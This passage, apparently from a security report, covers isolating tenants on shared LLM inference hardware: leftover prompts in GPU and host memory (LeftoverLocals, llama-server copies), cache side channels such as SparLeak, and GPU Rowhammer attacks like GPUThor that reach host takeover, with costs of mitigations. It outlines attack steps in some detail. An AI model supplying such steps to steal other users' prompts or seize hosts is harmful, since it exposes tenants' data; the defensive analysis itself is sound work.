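Virtual machines protect tenants from each other only if each tenant has a separate one. Many Kubernetes nodes are cloud virtual machines, but if pods from several tenants run on the same node, a container escape still exposes them all. Sharing one GPU between virtual machines also adds a risk, because NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager then has to run on the host. According to eSecurity Planet, a flaw in that software, CVE-2025-33220, could let a malicious virtual machine compromise the hypervisor.

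Virtual machine isolation can also fail for reasons unrelated to GPUs. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes CVE-2026-99999, a flaw in Linux's networking code with a severity score of 9.3. Researcher Paulos Yibelo showed that code inside a virtual machine could read the host's memory by sending specially made network packets. Yibelo did this on the live service of Vercel, a cloud company that runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine.

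Each packet returned about 32 bytes, so reading one megabyte would take roughly 33,000 packets. A program that can send packets continuously could do this without much difficulty, but it may have to read a lot of irrelevant memory before finding a prompt or a password. Yibelo also managed to crash and take over a host, but only on test machines set up like Vercel's. Vercel said no report showed anyone reading customers' files or secrets, and The Hacker News found no sign of real attacks.

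The kernel's developers have added a check to stop these packets, though the developer who wrote it calls it "a defence in depth measure" and notes that a fuller check is still missing. Hosts that run virtual machines therefore need prompt kernel updates as much as GPU machines need a current toolkit and driver. A separate virtual machine with its own GPU is still a much stronger boundary than a container, because a malicious image that gets past the toolkit needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the host's kernel, to reach another tenant.

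## Prompts left behind in GPU and host memory

Containers and virtual machines separate programs that run at the same time, but they do not necessarily erase what a program leaves in memory when it finishes. Freed memory keeps its old contents until something overwrites them, because erasing takes time and the next program normally writes its own data there anyway.

Separate address spaces do not solve this, since the same physical memory can belong to one tenant's address space now and another's a moment later. Something has to clear it in between, and the responsibility depends on where the memory goes next:

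| Memory | Responsible for clearing it | What normally happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that a server frees but keeps for later requests | The server | Old contents stay until new data overwrites them |
| Main memory passing to another process | The operating system | Linux clears it first |
| The GPU's large main memory, passing to another process | The GPU driver | NVIDIA's driver clears it after the first process frees it |
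| Small memories inside the GPU's computing units | The driver or the GPU | Depends on the maker |

GPU drivers did not always clear memory before giving it to another program. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes attacks in which a program received GPU memory that still held another program's data. One attack recovered images. According to a comment in NVIDIA's driver source code from 2023, the driver now clears freed memory by default on the GK110 chip (2012) and later ones. That covers the NVIDIA GPUs in today's data centres, although a driver setting can turn the clearing off.

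### The cost of clearing GPU memory

In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a user measured a delay that probably comes from this clearing. The user's program reserved 16 GB for a KV cache on an A10 data-centre card and freed it after every run. The first reservation took 20 to 30 milliseconds. Later ones took 300 to 400 milliseconds if they came within a tenth of a second after the memory was freed, but only 20 to 30 after a one-second pause. The driver apparently clears memory in the background, so a program has to wait only if it reserves the memory again immediately.

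If clearing explains the whole delay, the driver erases roughly 40 to 50 GB per second. In 2019, however, Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani estimated that erasing every modified page of GPU memory would take several seconds or even minutes, and proposed a system that erases memory selectively, based on its contents.

The forum user avoided the delay by having the process keep its freed memory in a pool. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that vLLM does something similar: it leaves GPU memory allocation to PyTorch, which keeps freed memory so that it rarely has to allocate more from the GPU. The driver still treats that memory as in use and does not clear it. Only the server could clear it between requests, but vLLM's prefix caching depends on keeping old blocks intact.

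### LeftoverLocals

The driver also has to clear the small memories inside the GPU, and several manufacturers' drivers failed to do so. The security company Trail of Bits disclosed this flaw in January 2024 as LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969).

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) explains that each computing unit in a GPU has its own fast memory, typically 16 to 64 KB. The article calls it local memory, and NVIDIA calls it shared memory. GPU programs use it as scratch space for values they need repeatedly. These programs are short, often performing a single step of a calculation, so when two processes share a GPU, one process's program may start just after the other's finishes.

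The affected GPUs did not clear local memory between one program and the next. An attacker's program could read local memory it had never written to and find what the previous program had left there. The attack needed no special privileges and worked between Docker containers. The victim would be unlikely to notice, because GPUs do not log such reads.

Trail of Bits tested this on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a card for desktop computers with 84 computing units and 64 KB of local memory in each:

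84 × 65,536 bytes ≈ 5.5 MB for each read

The victim ran llama.cpp with a 7-billion-parameter model of roughly 33 layers. An attacker who reads the 5.5 MB left behind by each layer gets about 181 MB in total. This matches the amount leaked in one pass through the model, although Trail of Bits describes it as the amount leaked per query. Generating a long answer takes a pass for every token, so the total for a query could be much larger.

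### Reconstructing the answer

Most of the 181 MB consists of fragments of the model's weights and of intermediate results. The attacker turned them into readable text in three steps:

1. The attacker compared the leaked weights with public models to identify the one the victim was using, then downloaded a copy.
2. The model's last layer combines about 128 MB of weights with a list of numbers that takes up only about 4 KB. This list fits into local memory, so the attacker could copy all of it.
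3. The attacker repeated the last layer's calculation with the downloaded weights, which gave the next token of the victim's answer.

Trail of Bits describes the reconstructed answers as highly faithful but gives no error rate. Some tokens were missing or appeared twice because the attacker's program ran at the wrong moment. Others were close but wrong, such as "Facebook" in a text that named similar companies.

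However, Trail of Bits modified llama.cpp for the demonstration. Its original routine for the last layer stored only partial results in local memory, so they replaced it with a more standard one that stored the whole list. They believed that a more complex calculation could work against the original routine but did not demonstrate it. The attack recovered answers rather than prompts, although an answer often repeats much of the question. The attacker also had to obtain the model's weights, which is normally possible with llama.cpp but not when an organisation has trained the model privately.

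### Which makers were affected

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the flaw on GPUs from three of them. Google found it on GPUs from a fourth maker.

| Maker | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected | Optional mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Affected | In the A17 and M3 chips. An older iPad also appeared fixed, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip was still vulnerable in January 2024 |
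| Qualcomm | Affected | Firmware 2.07, for some devices |
| Imagination | Affected, according to Google | Driver kit 23.3, December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | Not affected, as the company confirmed | None needed |
| Arm | Not affected, as the company confirmed | None needed |
| Intel | Not found on the devices tested | None announced |

Earlier researchers had found leaks of this kind on NVIDIA GPUs, including from local memory. Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA therefore already knew about the problem.

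INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) rates the flaw as medium severity, with a score of 6.5. Attackers must already be able to run programs on the victim's GPU, so they cannot exploit the flaw from elsewhere on the network.

### AMD's optional fix

AMD matters most for shared servers because the flaw affected its Instinct data-centre GPUs as well as its desktop cards. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists fixes for the MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X. The fixes add a mode in which the GPU runs one process at a time and clears what that process left behind before the next one starts. The mode is off by default, so a server is still exposed after the new driver is installed unless an administrator turns the mode on.

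The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes a mode in which the driver makes processes take turns on the GPU. Between processes, the driver runs a small GPU program that clears local memory and registers, which hold the values a computing unit is working on. If the GPU is divided into partitions, the administrator can turn the mode on or off for each one.

The fix only works if processes take turns on the GPU. Trail of Bits had found that one set of AMD drivers already cleared local memory, but with a separate GPU program that had to wait in the queue. An attacker's program could run after the victim's program and before the clearing program. The new mode makes other processes wait until the clearing is complete.

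AMD expects performance to fall further the more processes would otherwise have run at the same time, with a smaller loss from the clearing itself, but publishes no measurements of either. Two busy inference servers sharing a GPU could slow down considerably, since neither could use computing units that the other left idle. A server that has the GPU to itself should slow down only a little.

An operator could instead change every GPU program to erase its own local memory before it ends. Trail of Bits considers this difficult for most users, because the programs are often deep inside optimised libraries, and the compiler may remove the erasing instructions as unnecessary.

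### The same mistake in other GPU memory

Researchers have since reported two related flaws in AMD's GPUs. Both involve leftover data, but in different kinds of memory.

AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, first published in August 2024, covers CVE-2024-21969. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin had shown that a GPU program could read image data that another program had left in registers. AMD's remedy is the same optional mode.

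In February 2025 AMD disclosed CVE-2024-36353, which is potentially more serious because it affects the GPU's main memory, where an inference server keeps its weights and KV cache. According to AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, its Linux drivers did not clear this memory sufficiently, so another process on the same GPU could read what was left. Linux has included a fix since version 6.10. The flaw mainly concerns workstations and desktop cards. The Instinct models from the MI100 to the MI300X are not affected, and AMD does not believe that products using ROCm, its software for general computing on GPUs, are affected either.

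Like AMD, Intel has repeated the mistake. According to the 2024 survey, its integrated GPUs did not clear registers and shared memory when switching between programs. Trail of Bits tested an Intel GPU and found only zeros in local memory, but a clean result in one test does not rule out leaks in other models or other kinds of memory.

### LeftoverLocals in a Kubernetes cluster

LeftoverLocals is not a concern for most Kubernetes clusters, because they use NVIDIA GPUs. It could still matter in a cluster where pods from different tenants share an AMD Instinct GPU and the administrator has not turned on the new mode. Separate pods would not protect the tenants, since the attack crossed container boundaries.

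A data-centre GPU could leak more in each read than the desktop card. The MI300X has 304 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, about 20 MB in total. But Trail of Bits reconstructed answers only on the desktop card, and an attacker would have to adapt the method to another GPU, model and inference server. If the server processed many users' requests at once, the leaked data would also mix several answers.

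The attacker's program has to run while the victim is using the GPU. Giving each pod a whole GPU therefore prevents the attack, although the next pod might still find a few megabytes from the previous pod's last calculation. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were probably safe because they rarely let customers share a GPU without partitioning it, but had no conclusive evidence.

### Copies of prompts in llama-server's main memory

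An inference server also leaves text in main memory, where the choice of GPU makes little difference. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (September 2026), Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama measured how much text remains. They put a unique random marker in each prompt, sent the prompt to llama-server, and searched the server process's memory for the marker after the answer was complete.

When the model ran on the CPU, one request left 13 or 14 readable copies of its prompt in memory. In a second test, twelve simulated tenants used the same server one after another. The researchers could then recover text from 11 of them, in 110 copies totaling about 10.8 MB.

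They then moved part of the model to an 8 GB NVIDIA GPU and again searched the main memory. The model was Qwen3.5-9B:

| Time of search | Matches found |
|---|---|
| After one request | 9 |
| After two more requests | 16 |
| After 10 seconds without requests, in a separate measurement | 9 |
| After the server process had ended | 0 |

The paper is unclear about whether the 16 matches are copies or separate markers. If they are copies, three requests at nine copies each would have left 27, so the later requests probably overwrote some of the earlier text. In either case, old prompts remained in memory after new requests, and nothing was erased during ten seconds of idling.

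Ibrahim and colleagues used a debugger to trace the copies. llama-server makes some of them while unpacking the request and fitting it into the model's chat format. It leaves others behind when a piece of text outgrows its block of memory and the program moves it to a larger one. The C library that manages the server's memory then keeps the freed blocks for reuse without erasing them.

### Who could read the copies

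The attacker in this study is another program running under the same user account as the server, such as an editor plug-in on a personal computer. The study used Ubuntu, which normally prevents a program from reading the memory of a process it did not start, so a real attacker might also need administrator rights.

Kubernetes adds another barrier, because a pod normally cannot see another pod's processes, even if both run as root. The exceptions include privileged pods with access to the host's processes, and containers in the same pod if the operator lets them share a process list. An ordinary tenant would have to escape the container first, or exploit a memory error such as Bleeding Llama. The leftover copies make both attacks worse, because the attacker can also obtain prompts from users who left long ago.

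The same copies would probably appear on a machine with a data-centre GPU, because llama-server unpacks and formats requests on the main processor wherever the model runs. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only a partly offloaded model on one workstation, though a collaborator repeated the experiments on a separate research server and reported matching results. The study did not measure vLLM's memory, and the numbers may not apply there because its Python code handles text differently.

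### Clearing llama-server's memory

Ibrahim and colleagues also modified llama-server to overwrite some of its request buffers and clear the KV cache after use. When they repeated the test with twelve tenants, the number of copies fell from 110 to 78 and the volume of text from 10.8 MB to about 3.4 MB, but they still recovered text from 11 of the 12 tenants. The changes did not cover every place where the server copies text, and a single surviving copy is enough to expose a prompt.

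Clearing the KV cache changed the average response time by between −0.016 and +0.019 seconds, or less than 0.6%, over 50 requests to each of four models. This is plausible given the forum measurement. At 40 to 50 GB per second, a GPU could erase the 128 MiB KV cache for 1,024 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B in about 3 milliseconds.

The 0.6% does not include overwriting the text buffers, but those are much smaller than the KV cache, so overwriting them should also add little overhead. Losing prefix caching could add more, since clearing the KV cache after every answer leaves nothing to reuse. Clearing cache memory only when the server reassigns it would preserve prefix caching, but the old conversation would stay in memory until then.

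Operators who cannot modify the server can restart it between tenants or at regular intervals. The researchers found no copies in the memory regions they examined after the process ended. They did not check whether the physical memory still held the text, but Linux clears that memory before another process receives it. A restart interrupts everyone using the server, and the model has to load again. Giving each tenant a separate server avoids these interruptions.

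### Copies that reach the disk

Text written to disk can remain there after the process ends. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of the traces that language model programs leave on a computer, points to the swap file, where an operating system puts parts of main memory when memory runs short. An investigator may be able to recover a prompt from this file even if the program never logged it. Kubernetes machines usually run without swap, so this is mainly a risk on workstations.

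Logs are a more common problem. Ibrahim and colleagues tested LM Studio, a desktop program for running language models, and found complete prompts in its log files days after the requests. The logSensitiveData setting was on in their installation, and turning it off stopped LM Studio from logging complete prompts. They found no prompts in the files of Ollama's default installation. In a Kubernetes cluster, a server that logs prompts may expose them more widely, because many organisations copy all containers' logs to a central system.

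llama-server's slot saving also leaves conversations on disk, with no record of their owners. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the consequences with two clients that had different valid API keys. The second client loaded the first one's saved conversation in all 200 attempts. When it asked the model to continue, the answer contained the first client's secret in 126 of them. The result depended heavily on the model: Gemma and Qwen revealed the secret every time, Phi-4 once in 50 attempts. But the server had already given the second client the conversation in every case, so a model that happens not to repeat the secret is no protection. Until llama-server checks who owns a saved conversation, operators with several tenants should leave slot saving off.

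## Spying on or corrupting another GPU tenant through shared hardware

Clearing memory protects data that a program leaves behind, but not data that another tenant's server is still using. Two programs on one GPU have separate address spaces, but they share caches and memory chips, so one can learn about the other by measuring small delays. On some cards, it can also change the other's data.

### How separate programs affect each other

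All the computing units of an NVIDIA GPU share its L2 cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives read times on an RTX 3090 of roughly 100 nanoseconds from this cache and 300 from main GPU memory. When the cache is full, new data replaces older data, even if the older data belongs to another program. A spy program can fill part of the cache with its own data, wait, and time how long rereading it takes. A slow read suggests that another program has used that part of the cache.

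The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) is a similar cache for addresses. The GPU divides memory into pages, and the TLB records where recently used pages are in physical memory. If another program's memory accesses push out a page's entry, the next access to that page takes longer.

Programs that run at the same time, as they can under MPS, also compete for memory bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can deliver per second), so a burst of work in one program delays the other. Under time-slicing, only one program runs at a time, but the traces it leaves in the L2 cache and TLB can remain after the GPU switches to another program.

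Links between GPUs can leak in the same way. When a model runs on several cards, other traffic on a link can delay the results the cards exchange. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, cites studies of spying over NVIDIA's links. An attacker who uses a link may not need access to the victim's GPU, only to one connected to it.

MIG's separate caches and memory paths should remove most of these signals within a GPU.

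### SparLeak: spying on sparse attention

Comparing each new token with all the earlier ones is slow for long prompts, so some servers use sparse attention. They estimate which earlier tokens matter most and read only those tokens' keys and values. In an example in *SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), the model selected the top 10% of tokens from a prompt of about 2,000.

The selection depends on the text. Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B two medical queries that differed only in the illness (obesity or asthma), and the model concentrated on different parts of the same system prompt. Different words in an answer also produced different patterns, even words as similar as "health" and "healthy". Ordinary attention reads all the earlier tokens every time, so it does not reveal which ones matter.

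The SparLeak attack detects these patterns from another program on the same GPU. The spy program cannot see the server's data, but it can estimate which memory pages the server uses:

1. Before the attack, the attacker finds parts of the spy's own memory that compete for cache space with the pages holding the system prompt's KV cache.
2. During prefill, the spy measures how much of its data the server pushes out of the L2 cache. This shows roughly how often the server has read each page.
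3. During decode, the spy checks the TLB at about the pace at which the model produces tokens. A slow access suggests that the server has just used the competing page.
4. Each page holds several tokens, so the attacker estimates which of them the model selected. A trained classifier then turns the pattern into a guess about the query or the next token of the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on one type of GPU, the 48 GB NVIDIA L20, with LongChat-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. They used three methods of selecting tokens with each model. On average, the attack identified 90.9% of the facts it looked for in the queries and 87.3% of the tokens in the answers. The results for individual facts varied considerably across the nine combinations:

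| Fact in the query | Possible values | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 60 | 80.5% | 98.8% |
| Age group | 8 | 62.0% | 99.8% |
| Gender | 2 | 90.6% | 100.0% |
| Blood type | 8 | 55.2% | 99.8% |
| Entity in a financial question | 70 | 80.3% | 94.8% |
| Location in a legal question | 20 | 82.3% | 91.9% |

These figures probably overstate what an attacker could learn from real users. The medical queries came from templates filled in with patients' details, and people's own wording varies more. To recover answers, the classifier chose from a list of tokens prepared for the same kind of task, which is easier than choosing from the model's whole vocabulary.

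### What SparLeak needs

The attacker's code has to run on the victim's GPU while the server is answering. Chen and colleagues assume an unpartitioned GPU with default scheduling, which in a Kubernetes cluster corresponds to time-slicing. They also assume that the attacker knows the system prompt and that the server keeps its KV cache in the same place between requests.

The length of each program's turn on the GPU should matter too. The tested models took 50 to 70 milliseconds per token. GPUHammer (Lin et al.) gives 250 milliseconds as the default turn in some time-slicing systems. A server could produce four or five tokens in that time, and the spy would see the tokens' patterns mixed together.

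Page size also limits the attack. Chen and colleagues quote 10 to 30 KB of KV cache per token in each layer, but Llama 3 8B needs only 4 KiB by the standard formula. At that size, a 64 KiB page would hold 16 tokens and a 2 MiB page would hold 512. They tested the effect of page size separately, but only with groups of 5 to 20 tokens. Their main results come from real measurements, so their server evidently exposed enough detail, but a server with larger pages should expose less.

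Chen and colleagues report that the attack kept more than 90% of its effectiveness under realistic noise and changes to the model. Batching could be a greater obstacle, because the server reads several users' KV caches in one pass, but the main experiments do not vary the number of simultaneous users.

The attacker can train the classifier on a copy of the model. Collecting the training data took about an hour for facts in queries and 13 to 20 hours for answers. An attacker without a copy can send chosen queries to the victim's server and record the patterns. This method reduced average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The spy slowed the server by less than 8%, so an operator might not notice it.

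Chen and colleagues did not test MIG, which the L20 does not support. MIG's separate L2 caches should block the measurements during prefill, but the decode measurements use a TLB technique from a 2023 study whose title includes "Challenging Isolation Guarantees of NVIDIA MIG", so MIG may not stop the whole attack.

The researchers tried replacing some of the selected tokens with random ones. Replacing 30% of them lowered the attack's average success rate against Llama 3 8B from 90% to 73%, but it also lowered the model's answer-quality score from 0.48 to 0.16. Turning off sparse attention is a better defence for operators who can accept slower answers to long prompts. Giving each tenant a separate GPU keeps a spy off the victim's GPU without changing the model, although the links between GPUs may still leak information. Chen and colleagues report no response from NVIDIA.

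### Answers in the host processor's cache

An attacker may also recover answers without using the GPU. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) spied on the host processor's cache. After the GPU chooses a token, the inference server converts it to text by looking up the token's number in a table on the host. Different tokens occupy different parts of the table, so each lookup leaves a slightly different trace in the cache.

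The spy program detects when the server calls the lookup code, then measures the cache. Many tokens leave similar traces, so the attacker sorts them into groups and uses a language model to work out which word sequence makes sense. Weiss and colleagues tested two inference frameworks on a laptop and a desktop computer and report recovering answers with the correct meaning. They also demonstrated the attack on the OpenClaw agent. They name two tokeniser libraries as vulnerable, from llama.cpp and Hugging Face, and many other programs include these libraries.

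The attacker's program must run at the same time as the server and on the same physical processor core. Simultaneous multithreading makes this possible by letting one core run two threads. The attacker's program and the server must also use the same copy of the tokeniser's code. Programs on one workstation often share a library automatically, but containers built from different images normally have their own copies.

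MIG makes no difference because the leak is outside the GPU. Cache noise makes individual measurements unreliable, but the precise timing and the language model compensate for much of it. Operators can reserve whole processor cores for each tenant or turn off multithreading. Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35% from turning off multithreading.

### Rowhammer: changing data without access to it

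Shared GPU memory can let one tenant corrupt another's data as well as spy on it. The memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in closely packed rows. The charges leak away, so the memory refreshes them many times per second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row repeatedly between refreshes, which can make nearby rows lose charge fast enough that some of their bits flip. Separate address spaces do not prevent this because the program never accesses the data it changes.

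Memory makers add a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overload it by reading other rows as decoys.

More than a decade after Rowhammer became known in ordinary main memory, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar used GPUHammer to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and turned off its error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors. They tested four of the card's many memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four. They found none on an A100 data-centre card or a laptop RTX 3080.

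One flip was enough to ruin a model. A 16-bit weight consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, much like a number in scientific notation. Changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶:

0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655

Lin and colleagues tested four bit flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The most damaging flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. Two of the flips hit the exponent of a weight, and the other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect. They did not test language models, although these often use 16-bit weights too.

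The attacker must share the GPU with the victim and get one of the victim's weights stored in memory where a bit can be flipped. In the demonstration, the attacker found such a bit in their own memory, then freed that memory for the victim to use. This relied on a memory manager that reuses freed space immediately. The researchers did not test NVIDIA's ordinary allocation method, which takes longer to reuse freed space.

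The researchers expect MIG to prevent this kind of tampering because MIG keeps tenants' data in different memory banks. The A6000 does not support MIG, so its owners have to rely on ECC, which repairs single-bit flips. In the researchers' tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, and it takes up about 6.5% of the card's memory.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on ECC, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD's *GPUHammer* gives similar advice for its GDDR6 cards, although the researchers had not tested any of them. Some newer NVIDIA cards have ECC inside the memory chips, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that this ECC turns on automatically.

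### From bit flips to control of the host

In 2026, researchers turned from model weights to a more valuable target, the page tables in GPU memory, which map each program's addresses to locations in memory. If an attacker flips the right bit in a page table, an address can point to someone else's memory. The attacker can then rewrite the table to gain access to the rest of GPU memory, and sometimes to the host's main memory.

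Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two teams that independently took over a host this way, one with an attack called GDDRHammer and the other with GeForge. Both attacks need the host's IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and Schneier says it is off by default in BIOS settings. A third attack, GPUBreach, worked even with the IOMMU on.

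ECC still stopped all three because they caused too few flips. GPUThor then increased the number enormously. Earlier attacks read the decoy rows as often as the rows next to their target, which wasted much of the available time. GPUThor reads the important rows far more often and still avoids the memory's built-in defence. Lin and colleagues compare the results on the same type of card:

| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an RTX A6000 |
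|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

The most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, an A5000, had 377,552 bit flips per GB. Without ECC, the researchers could take over a host in about a minute on each of the four cards they tested (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). With GPUHammer's method, the same attack took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

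### How GPUThor gets past ECC

On these cards, every 16 bytes of data have one extra byte for ECC. ECC can repair one flipped bit, and it can detect two but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single error in a fourth bit, in which case ECC changes that bit too and reports a successful repair.

There were so many flips that some fell close together. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 places across the four cards where two bits flipped within 16 bytes, and two places where three did. They then turned ECC on and hammered four banks of the A6000, which caused 94 errors that ECC could not repair and one that it repaired wrongly.

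An attacker can use these errors in three ways:

- **Crashes.** An error that ECC cannot repair stops every program on the card and requires a reset. The attack caused about one such error per hour. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as in one study of cloud machines, the card is unavailable for more than a fifth of the time.
- **Takeover through detected errors.** The driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs. A GPU program can use a corrupted page table during that time, and the researchers gained root access to a host with its IOMMU off.
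- **Takeover through silent errors.** After a wrong repair, nothing crashes and the attacker has no deadline. The researchers gained root access this way even with the IOMMU on.

The takeovers are harder with ECC on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, although the final stage took less than two minutes. The attacker also had the GPU to themselves, so they could predict where data would be in memory. Other tenants' activity would make this less predictable. However, the attacker does not need a victim on the GPU at the same time, because root access to the host exposes every inference server on the machine.

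Lin and colleagues tested ECC only on the A6000, because the other cards were in the cloud and the provider did not let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly reports takeovers with ECC on for all four cards. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack than the A6000, since it accounted for 306 of the 387 double flips.

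### Which cards are at risk

Many cards in inference servers have not shown bit flips. GPUThor caused none on the A10, L4 or L40, which also use GDDR6, or on an RTX 4090 or A30, which use other types of memory. These cards may still be vulnerable, because a different access pattern might get past their built-in defences.

The GPUHammer tests found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre card with HBM2e memory. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA also says that tests on GDDR6X and HBM2e memory produced none. The Next Web, however, relays a report that GPUThor could still take over a machine with an A100. Lin and colleagues write that the card's ECC has the same weakness against triple flips, but an attacker would first have to cause such flips.

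MIG's protection against the newer attacks is also uncertain. Keeping tenants in separate memory banks should stop one tenant from flipping bits in another's weights. But a takeover starts with the attacker's own page tables, and neither the GPUHammer nor the GPUThor paper tests a takeover under MIG.

### NVIDIA's advice after GPUThor

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and the company published new guidance on 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a group that supports shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as a complete defence, and now recommends an active IOMMU alongside it. NVIDIA also advises operators to review who shares their GPUs and to use data-centre products where they need more assurance. The flaw has no CVE identifier.

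NVIDIA says that the IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of a host, which fits the test results reasonably well. On the A6000, 95 errors got past ECC. Of those that were detected, 26 were suitable for a takeover with the IOMMU off. Only the single silent error worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU does not prevent crashes.

The flaw is in the memory chips, so a driver update cannot fully fix it. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger ECC and better Rowhammer defences in future hardware. Until operators have such cards, the safest choice is not to let tenants who distrust each other run their own programs on the four vulnerable GPU models. The demonstrated attack needs a specially written GPU program, so a user who can only send prompts to an inference server cannot carry it out.

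Operators can also watch for unexpected resets, warnings that the card has replaced faulty rows, and a sudden rise in corrected memory errors. These signs are incomplete because the counter for corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand, and a silent error does not trigger a row replacement. The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web, so operators of the affected cards have more reason to check these settings soon.

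## Keeping tenants apart: what each design costs

Giving every tenant a separate machine would prevent most of the leaks described so far, but it costs the most. An organisation with one GPU and two departments has cheaper options, which differ in how much of the GPU they waste and what they protect.

### Two departments on one 40 GB GPU

Suppose both departments use Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. The organisation could run one server for everyone, two servers that take turns on the GPU (time-slicing), or two servers in separate 20 GB MIG instances. Each copy of the weights takes 16 GB, and each token takes 131,072 bytes of KV cache. Ignoring other overheads:

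one shared server: (40 − 16) GB ÷ 131,072 bytes ≈ 183,000 tokens

two separate servers: (20 − 16) GB ÷ 131,072 bytes ≈ 30,500 tokens each

Together, the separate servers hold a third as many tokens as the shared one, because the second copy of the weights takes up the rest of the memory. If a typical conversation has 4,000 tokens, the shared server has room for 45 conversations and each separate server has room for seven. Separation also limits the longest prompt. The shared server can hold a conversation of 128,000 tokens, while a separate server runs out of memory at 30,500.

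Storing the weights at 8 bits reduces the cache lost to separation from two thirds to a quarter, perhaps with some loss of quality. Each copy of the weights then takes 8 GB, so the shared server can cache about 244,000 tokens and each separate server about 91,500.

Two servers are also slower when both are busy, because each needs its own pass through the weights, while a shared server produces tokens for both departments in one pass. With short conversations, where the weights make up most of the data the GPU reads, separation could roughly halve the total output. If one department is idle, time-slicing gives the other the whole GPU's speed. A MIG instance never gets more than its own part, and two of NVIDIA's 3g.20gb instances leave one of the GPU's seven compute slices unused.

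MIG does not reduce the cache further in this example. Time-sliced servers must also stay within 20 GB each for both to fit, but nothing enforces that limit.

Many operators nevertheless avoid MIG for language models. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) cites its coarse sizes, limited memory and slow reconfiguration, and describes MPS as the preferred method. These objections matter most when the workload keeps changing, which is less likely with two departments and one model. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that under MPS, competition for caches and memory often causes unpredictable delays. *C2CServe* (2026) proposes a design that avoids MIG's memory limit on machines with a very fast link between processor and GPU by keeping the weights in main memory and streaming them to the MIG instances. However, sharing the link weakens the isolation between instances.

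### What each design protects

| Problem | One shared server | Two time-sliced servers | Two MIG instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing prompts through the prefix cache | Possible without salts | Stopped between departments | Stopped between departments |
| Memory error that leaks a server's main memory | Exposes both departments | Exposes one department | Exposes one department |
| Mix-up of slots or KV blocks | Can expose either department | Stays within one department | Stays within one department |
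| Request that crashes the server | Stops both departments | Other server normally continues | Other server continues |
| One server using up GPU memory | No second server to harm | Possible | Stopped |
| Spying or Rowhammer by a GPU program | Only if an attacker can run one | Only if an attacker can run one | Partly stopped |
| Container escape or driver flaw | Exposes both departments | Exposes both departments | Exposes both departments |

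Most of the improvement comes from giving each of the two departments its own server, however the servers share the GPU. Each department also needs its own API key and its own directories for saved slots and other cached files. Otherwise, one department could use the other's server or read its files.

The choice between time-slicing and MIG matters more when tenants run their own programs. If an administrator runs both servers and the departments only send prompts, neither department can start a spy program on the GPU without first taking over a server. MIG is still the better choice if the GPU supports it, because it protects each server's share of memory with little overhead. Tenants who can deploy their own containers need separate virtual machines, because all three designs put tenants on the same host.

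### GIFT: checking who owns data on the GPU

GIFT, which Shi and colleagues built after their experiment with Alice and Bob, aims to make a shared server safer without a second copy of the weights. It moves control of the GPU from vLLM to a small monitor in a separate virtual machine. vLLM still schedules requests, but it has to go through the monitor to run each GPU program.

The monitor labels stretches of GPU memory by owner, either a user or the model itself. One user's data is usually stored together, for example in a KV block or in one row of a table of intermediate results, so one label can cover many values. For a simple operation on a batch of 32 requests with 4,096 values each, GIFT needs 2 × 32 + 1 = 65 steps, while following every value through the operation's seven instructions would take 7 × 32 × 4,096 = 917,504.

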